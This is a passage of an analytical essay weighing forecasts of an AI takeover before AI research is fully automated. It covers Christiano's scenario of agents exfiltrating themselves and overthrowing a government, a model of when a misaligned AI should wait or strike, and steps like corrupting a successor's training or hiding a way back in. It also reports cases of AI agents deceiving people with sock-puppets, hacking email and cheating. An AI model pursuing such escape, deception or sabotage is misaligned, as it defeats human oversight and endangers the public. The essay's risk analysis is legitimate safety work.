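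Next, the agents copy themselves out of the company, and billions of copies take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet. That is far more AI labour than one company could supply today. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, so running a billion would take 50 times as much computing power, or AI that needs a fiftieth as much computing power to do the same work. An intelligence explosion might make AI that efficient. Otherwise the agents would need other companies' data centres, where more people could notice them.

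Finally, the agents overthrow the US government. Until then, officials could in principle order the data centres shut down. By Christiano's definition, the takeover is complete once such an order would no longer work, even if the agents have not openly challenged anyone. He told Patel that it was urgent to find out whether AI capable of this is three, six or 12 months away.

The AI's motive is much the same as in Greenblatt's scenario. Training rewards a high score, and a system that pursues one may come to treat people as obstacles. In the lectures, Christiano cited a Claude agent that invented a second user to vouch for its malicious code. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent also hacked the software maintainer's email. The agent deceived real people to finish a task, which shows how pursuing a score can lead to deception, but not that an AI would want lasting power.

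### Where full automation falls in the scenario

In his September statement, Christiano tied the feedback loop in AI research to full automation, and he expects people to lose control during the explosion that follows. In his main scenario, takeover therefore comes after full automation or very close to it, though he does not give separate probabilities for takeover before and after that point.

His reasoning also allows for an earlier loss of control. Partial automation already speeds up research, and agents could use their access and hacking skill to seize a company's computers while they still lacked research taste. But those agents would be much less capable than the ones in the scenario. They would probably have to finish automating AI research themselves, without the staff noticing, before they could challenge a government.

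Christiano's 10% therefore affects forecasts differently from the 10% yearly risk in the earlier illustration, which applied throughout the years before full automation. If most of his risk falls after full automation, it mainly changes the chance that people will still be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

### Whether AI trained in data centres could cope outside them

During an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do most of their training inside data centres, on simulated tasks. Systems can perform worse when they move from simulation to reality, which engineers call the "sim-to-real gap". For example, a robot that walks well in a simulator may fall over on a real floor. A superintelligence with the same weakness might run a research company brilliantly but fail at politics or war.

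Christiano expects a superintelligence to learn well from real-world experience, so it would not have to practise everything in advance. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If a skill takes a person 10,000 hours to learn, 10,000 copies of the system could gather that much experience in an hour, provided they could pool what they learned and did not need to learn it in sequence.

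Current systems are poor at pooling experience in this way. On another of Patel's podcasts, which 张 describes in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, the engineer Charlie O'Neill said that models start to lose their general abilities after hundreds of small updates, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but adds less knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that if no intelligence explosion has happened by 2036, the most likely reason will be a lasting sim-to-real gap.

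Christiano's argument depends on research during the explosion solving this problem. That is plausible, since companies would have enormous amounts of AI labour to put into it. But if AIs can learn how to learn only through long practice in the real world, researchers could not give them that ability through simulations alone, and AI companies lack data on most kinds of work.

The gap also matters less for some steps than for others. An agent that takes over its own company works with the same kinds of software it trained on. The break-ins of 2026 showed that hacking skills already transfer, since Claude broke into real companies' systems during what it took to be an exercise. But its judgement about where it was did not transfer. An AI that misread a government in the same way could expose itself long before it was strong enough to win.

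Physical power may be the slowest part of a takeover. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by next year to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That is far short of running factories or an army. However, an AI that controlled the computers behind payments, communications and supply chains might get people to do physical work for it.

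### Why weak security makes slowing down costly

If a company noticed that its AI was becoming dangerous, it could slow down. Christiano worries that this would have a serious downside because AI companies cannot protect their work. While the company waited, an adversary such as China could steal the model, or the methods for building it, and quickly move ahead.

Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of a rival. With good security, it could stop development for up to a year without falling behind. If the rival stole its work on the day it stopped, the theft would erase the lead, and each month of delay could put the company a month behind. Its leaders would have a strong reason to continue even if they could see their models going wrong, much like OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027*.

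Recent break-ins support the concern. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. According to Constantin, they reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code and could have extracted most of the companies' work on algorithms. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. If amateurs can do this, a government's spies presumably can too.

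A stolen method is only useful to someone with enough chips to apply it, so a rival short of computing power could not immediately match the company it robbed, though the theft would still shorten that company's lead. A stolen model would be useful sooner, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one.

### The call to pause algorithmic work now

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their methods for reinforcement learning and for pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, until they can protect the results. He told Patel that "they should stop that right now". Such methods spread even without theft, and he thinks continuing to produce secrets that an adversary can take is bad for American national security.

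Christiano thinks that fixing security would take at least several months and possibly six to 12. If dangerous AI is three to 12 months away, a company that waits for a clearer warning before starting might not finish in time to slow down safely. An early pause would also give the company time to work on alignment while people could still follow the research.

The pause would delay AI by less than its own length, because companies could keep adding computing power. In one version of Cotra's calculation, better software used to supply half of AI progress. Software then began improving three times as fast, which doubled overall progress and raised software's share to three-quarters. If software stopped improving, AI would advance at a quarter of its current pace, and a pause of six to 12 months would delay later milestones by about four and a half to nine months. The delay could be longer if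 the work was slow to restart.

Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, but he did not say whether anyone there did. Those two companies could not stop the whole industry, since Google DeepMind's models have been nearly as capable as theirs. A rival with its own good ideas would also narrow the gap during the pause without stealing anything.

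Another objection is that a pause now would waste public support for stopping later. One argument in the debate Patel hosted between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo was that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". A later pause might win more support, but according to Christiano it would work only if the companies had already fixed their security. They could start that work immediately, even if they rejected the rest of his proposal.

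### Why revenue growth might slow while research speeds up

Patel also asked why revenue growth is slowing if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Slower growth would also push back a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which used the leading AI company's revenue as one of the ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive.

Both trends could be real. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas most customers pay for help with work that is harder to specify. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits how productive they are at work. An AI company can reorganise its research around what its models do well, which may be harder for an ordinary office to do.

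Growth rates can also fall while sales rise by more each year. If a company's revenue grows from $10 billion to $30 billion in one year and to $70 billion in the next, the second increase is twice the first, but the growth rate falls from 200% to 133%. A company that gave more of its chips to research would also have fewer left to serve customers.

Slowing revenue is therefore weak evidence against faster AI research, but it is better evidence against the later parts of Christiano's scenario, in which AI has to succeed in unfamiliar situations without a company arranging the work around it. If the models cannot yet learn an ordinary job, they would have to improve a great deal before they could outmanoeuvre a government. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion to provide that improvement, while a sceptic can reasonably take slowing revenue as a sign of how much improvement is still needed.

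### How other forecasters compare

Most other forecasters have given dates for very capable AI rather than for a takeover:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027 | About 33%, if nobody slows |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65%, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
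| Erdil | The same event | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

Christiano is thus slightly more cautious about the coming year than most of the AI Futures Project. Patel's view has moved closer to Christiano's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier this year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

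Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should have become shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and considers it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year. An event with a 10% chance fits that description, so he and Christiano may disagree less about the danger than about how to describe it. Mowshowitz also thinks that a plan should still work if the crucial events come after 2027. This is a good test for a pause, since companies might have to maintain it for longer than they expect.

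In August, Greenblatt estimated a much lower chance of a takeover, averaging about 3% or 4% a year, compared with about 21% a year in Christiano's full-speed case. Greenblatt's estimate does not assume full speed, and it came before October's mathematics and METR's report, so the two now disagree less than these figures suggest.

Even Erdil's 20% would be a high chance of something so disruptive, and both he and Kokotajlo thought society needs a serious plan. They also said the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. They disagreed about timing and about how AI systems would treat people once the systems were far more numerous and intelligent than people. Current models mostly seem pleasant, and part of the debate was about how well that predicts their successors' behaviour. If it is a good guide, superintelligence could arrive as soon as Christiano fears without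 taking over. But good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence, because a model that seeks approval would behave the same way while people were still grading it.

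## The case against a takeover before full automation

A takeover before full automation would be harder than the one Christiano describes. Weaker AI systems would have to succeed while a company's staff still directed much of the work, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Those systems might lack the necessary skills, be better off waiting, or alert people by causing smaller disasters first. Some sceptics also doubt that AI will advance fast enough to take over, or that society will give it the chance.

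### Whether research skill comes first

AI companies train their systems especially hard on AI research, where many results are easy to check. They have no comparable way to teach an AI to run a chip factory, supply an army or outmanoeuvre a government. If AI learns these skills last, it will automate AI research before it can take over.

Greenblatt's median forecasts have AI able to replace remote workers before it could take over. In an early 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Greenblatt gave a median date of January 2030 for AI that helps a company as much as making all its researchers work ten times faster. The median delay from then was 1.5 years until AI could replace virtually all remote workers, and two years until AI could plausibly take over at once if people had taken no countermeasures. Greenblatt later moved the 2030 date back by one to two years.

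At a tenfold boost, AI would supply about 90% of the useful research labour. If AI could also do the work people still did, research would then be fully automated by Cotra's test, and a takeover two years later would come well after full automation.

Greenblatt planned to judge the tenfold boost by what credible people inside AI companies said. By that standard, Anthropic may have already reached it, since its staff estimated that AI made them work about 12 times as fast in 2026. Two years after that would be 2028. But Claude led only a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, so the speedup the staff reported is probably weaker than the one Greenblatt had in mind.

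In spring 2026, Greenblatt gave new forecasts on the Redwood Research blog and compared them with Cotra's:

| Milestone | Cotra's median | Greenblatt's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research parity | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in industry | Mid-2032 | No separate forecast |
| Parity in industry and conflict | No separate forecast | Late 2034 |

Parity in industry and conflict covers everything that helps maintain and improve AI's supply chain or win wars. It includes mining, construction, robotics, hacking, logistics and strategy, and it requires factories that can run without people. An AI that seized power before parity would probably still depend on people to keep its chips and power stations working.

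The gap of more than three and a half years between Greenblatt's two medians overstates the likely delay. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is two years, but both steps go quickly in only 36% of cases, so the median for the two together is 12 years. Subtracting the first step's median from the combined median would give ten years for the second step, when its median is two.

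The delay is also likely to be shorter if the first milestone comes early, because whatever made progress fast would probably keep it fast. For the step from research parity to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), Greenblatt's median delay was half the difference between the median dates. If the same ratio held for industry and conflict, the delay would be a little under two years.

In August, Greenblatt told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the median date for AI that beats people at any job was around 2033, two or three years after the median for full automation. But once AI had fully automated its own research, Greenblatt expected it to reach that level within about a year. Greenblatt also thought that, on the most likely course, misalignment would become very concerning around 2029. Although that is before the median for full automation, Greenblatt didn't necessarily expect the danger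 to come first, because the most likely date usually falls before the median when some futures take much longer than others. These forecasts came before METR's November report, after which many other forecasters brought their dates forward.

Even a delay of one or two years would put full automation before a takeover. However, an AI may not need all these skills to begin one. Greenblatt suggested that AI systems might corrupt the values of a company's next model. They would need only research skill, access to training and the ability to deceive the company's staff to do this, and their successors could acquire the other skills.

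A takeover plan could begin before full automation, but people could still stop it for some time after it began. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time when people drop out of AI research, the point of no return, and the time when AI is visibly in charge. Corrupting one model would not by itself be a point of no return, since the company could still go back to an earlier model.

The delay would be longer if general skills require slow practice in the real world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive shortly after AI research is automated. Reed argues that an AI can become good at solving problems only by encountering them, which takes time no matter how many copies a company runs in its data centres.

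Patel replies that narrow research often produces general methods. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to improve translation, and they first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding. Patel also helped with a study of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers could produce without expertise in other fields.

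This suggests that automating AI research would improve many other skills, though not necessarily at the same rate. Patel points out that current AI can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but cannot edit his videos.

### Whether a misaligned AI would wait

An AI that expects to be much stronger next year has little reason to risk a takeover this year. But by then the company may have replaced it, retrained it or discovered its plans. Let *p*₀ be its chance of success now, *p*₁ its chance in a year, and *s* the chance that it lasts the year with its goals and access intact. If it cares only about eventual success, acting now is better when

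*p*₀ > *s* · *p*₁

Suppose waiting a year would raise its chance of success to 60%. Its best choice then depends on its chance today and on how likely people are to remove it:

| Chance of success now | Monthly risk of removal | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | Wait |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | Act now |
| 20% | 5% | 32% | Wait |
| 20% | 10% | 17% | Act now |

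In the first row, the AI has a 28% chance of lasting 12 months (0.9^12), so its chance of success if it waits is about 17% (28% of 60%). At a monthly risk of 20%, it has only a 7% chance of lasting the year, so even a 5% chance of success today is better than waiting.

Waiting becomes more attractive if the AI's successors might share its goals. In the last row, suppose a replacement has a 50% chance of sharing the AI's goals and, if it does, also has a 60% chance of success. The chance of success from waiting then rises from 17% to 38%, well above the 20% chance from acting now.

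An attempted takeover before full automation is much more likely than a successful one. Suppose 20 misaligned systems each have a 5% chance of attempting a takeover in that period, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the systems act independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one tries and a 5% chance that at least one succeeds.

The argument for waiting also depends on the AI judging its chances well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents misunderstood how the company scored them. Claude mistook real companies' systems for a simulation. An AI that made a similar error could believe it had a 20% chance of success when it had only 5%, and act too early. Such errors make early attempts more likely but don't improve their chance of success.

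An agent whose only goal is a high score on today's task has no reason to wait until it is stronger. The argument for waiting therefore applies mainly to systems with long-term goals. Such systems are likely to be more dangerous, but nobody has clearly observed them in ordinary use.

Tampering with its successor's training, or hiding a way back into the company's computers, would be less risky for an AI than a revolt and would reduce the danger of being replaced. A misaligned AI persuaded by the argument for waiting might therefore take these steps before full automation and seize power only afterwards.

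### Whether smaller disasters would make people stop

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AI would cause terrible accidents before it could take over. For example, a company might put an AI in charge and ask it to maximise the quarter's profits. The AI could inflate the company's earnings, and the company might collapse six months later, as Enron did. Patel expected the damage from such cases to grow from billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and he expected people to die. If an AI killed 1,000 people to increase quarterly profits, he thought, society might insist on solving alignment before going further. He admitted this might be too hopeful.

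His argument is strongest before full automation, when AI systems are more likely to fail visibly and a company's staff can still investigate what went wrong. The staff can also continue some research without the systems they no longer trust.

Greenblatt agreed that increasingly severe warnings were plausible, but doubted that people would respond well. The United States and China might both know that they had not fixed the underlying problem but continue because they were racing each other. It would be unclear whether the problem could lead to a takeover, and the arguments would be complicated. Officials might decide that the accidents were bad but manageable.

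Companies could also train their models only against the kinds of cheating they had seen, which would make the problem look smaller without solving it. Greenblatt thought cheating might then settle at a rate low enough for companies to keep using AI widely but high enough to cause extreme incidents.

Suppose AI systems cause 100 accidents in one year, each costing $1 million, and ten the next year, each costing $20 million. The number of accidents has fallen by 90%, but the total damage has doubled. A company could report the drop in accidents as progress, even though a critic could cite the rise in damage as a warning.

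Outsiders could tell a real fix from a superficial one only if they knew how the company had changed its training and whether the change also worked on kinds of cheating it had not trained against. Greenblatt said that AI companies do not publish enough to answer even basic questions about this. People could therefore respond seriously to a disaster and still allow development to resume too soon.

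The incidents of 2026 somewhat support Greenblatt's reply. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused some of its training, but neither company stopped for long. However, the incidents did little lasting damage and killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster like the one Patel described.

A warning is also useful only if it comes early enough. If one company were six months from full automation when a disaster happened, governments would have to agree on a response within those six months. But a large disaster while AI was still much weaker could lead to years of restrictions, even if companies opposed them. Patel's argument gives some reason to think an early takeover is less likely, but it depends on when the first serious disaster happens and what people demand before work resumes.

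### Whether AI can improve itself fast enough

People can accept that AI is becoming much more capable and still doubt that it will transform the world soon. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and scale. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, mainly disputes the speed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated in September that the feedback from AI self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

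He expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

In the model Chan and colleagues use, progress speeds up if the ratio *r* is above 1, and historical estimates of it are about 1.4. If Naam measures the strength of the feedback in the same way, his estimate implies that *r* is only 0.1 to 0.2. The difference would greatly affect what happens after full automation, but even weak feedback would allow a burst of progress.

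Suppose software quality normally triples every year, and full automation makes it improve ten times as fast at first. If β is 1 and *r* is 0.7, the growth rate falls in proportion to *A*^(−0.3) as software improves. Starting from *A* = 1, software quality after one year is

*A* = (1 + 0.3 · 10 · ln 3)^(1/0.3) ≈ 129

This is about 4.4 years of normal software progress in one year, although by the end software is improving only 2.3 times as fast as normal. With *r* at 0.2, the same start gives 2.6 years of progress, and the pace is back to normal by the end of the year. Feedback that weak would probably also make the initial jump smaller. So even if Naam is right that no runaway explosion is coming, people could still have to deal with several years of progress in one year.

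Other, more practical limits make an extreme intelligence explosion less likely, but a takeover might not require one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that runaway growth in the strictest mathematical sense requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation needed a three-month training run, a company could complete only four a year. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste.

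*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside AI companies. A projection based on METR's time horizons and a general index of AI capabilities implied that on September 1 the best AI could complete 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Google's data gave about nine minutes. When he compared estimates for the same models, the gap narrowed to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

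These times are short partly because of the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which is useful if staff can discard the failures. So research does not always require high reliability. A secret takeover probably would require it, because one visible mistake could expose the plan. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against an early takeover than against AI speeding up research.

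Naam considers the objections that the capability index might be unsuitable for the comparison, that some of the companies' tasks might be impossible, and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled also contradicts his September claim that there were no signs of acceleration. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

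Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is also suspicious of METR's report because METR has close ties to the AI industry and published it shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. That is a good reason to want the redacted evidence, but it does not show that METR's estimate is wrong. METR had also criticised Anthropic for understating its acceleration in August, which makes it less likely that the company simply wanted to exaggerate it.

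If Naam is right, people will have more time to solve alignment, but misaligned systems will also have more years to act before full automation. The economics writer Noah Smith said in an introduction to Naam's essay that he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he later doubted that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether one will happen.

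### Whether AI will remain a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. After a technology is invented, people and organisations still have to learn where it works and when to trust it. If they adopt AI cautiously, a misaligned system will have few opportunities to seize anything important.

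In September 2026, Narayanan applied this view to Anthropic's figures on its own automation. Delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They deliver software moderately faster but still need people, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, even if AI could do every task someone can specify.

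Narayanan thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because this helps them stay in control. They do not have to check every task if they have enough opportunities to oversee the process as a whole. A takeover before full automation would therefore have to get past people who were still doing essential work.

The weakness in this argument is that companies have strong reasons to remove the human bottleneck. Narayanan concedes that control could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and suggests that governments regulate this directly. He welcomed a statement by OpenAI that companies "should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". But OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if human work were slowing the company down, it would have to decide how much of that work to keep.

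Slow adoption outside AI companies might not do much to prevent a takeover. AI companies have adopted their own systems quickly, and an AI that began a takeover inside one could gain a great deal of power before hospitals, factories or armies had learned to use AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress, and that people can control it safely without aligning it.

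The two sides still agree on much of what to expect before full automation. In November 2025, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology, and mostly a tool, until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. They also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because something else would hold it back.

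Both sides also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, but they disagreed about how it might arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that strong AGI would require feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

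Some of the shared predictions now look wrong. Both sides thought AI would be unable to work independently for long periods before strong AGI, and that it would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated for days without permission, and AI produced major results in mathematics. The *AI 2027* forecasts have also moved earlier. In late 2025, the median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, but a year later the forecast was for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

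The agreement on safety has held up better. Both sides said that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or technology companies, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They disagreed about whether control methods that do not depend on alignment would work on strong AGI, but agreed that these methods help with weaker systems, which would have to carry out any takeover before full automation.

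### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

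Participants disagreed about how easily AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. In sixteen interviews, participants raised doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, citing computing power in eleven and data in five. But only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, so most of the doubts were about speed or difficulty.

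Many participants expected AI to displace people from the research as it improved. A professor said that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Narayanan hopes for the opposite. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. If they are right, people may stay involved in choosing research directions for longer than in running experiments.

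Outsiders might not see how far the automation of AI research had gone. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that could do research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Secrecy would weaken Patel's argument that people would stop after smaller disasters, since a company could have accidents that nobody else heard about.

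The participants were also divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the real danger. A limit could also block useful work if set too early, and would be useless if set too late. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and some who were sceptical of red lines preferred mandatory reporting.

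Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so their finding that 20 of the 25 saw a severe risk cannot be generalized to AI researchers as a whole. One author developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted some of the answers into them. The researchers also asked about automation and intelligence explosions, not about whether a takeover might come before full automation.

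The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics have less at stake in the companies' success, but several described pressure to be sceptical, and one said that people who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". All the interviews took place before the incidents and mathematical results of 2026, so some participants on either side may have changed their minds since.
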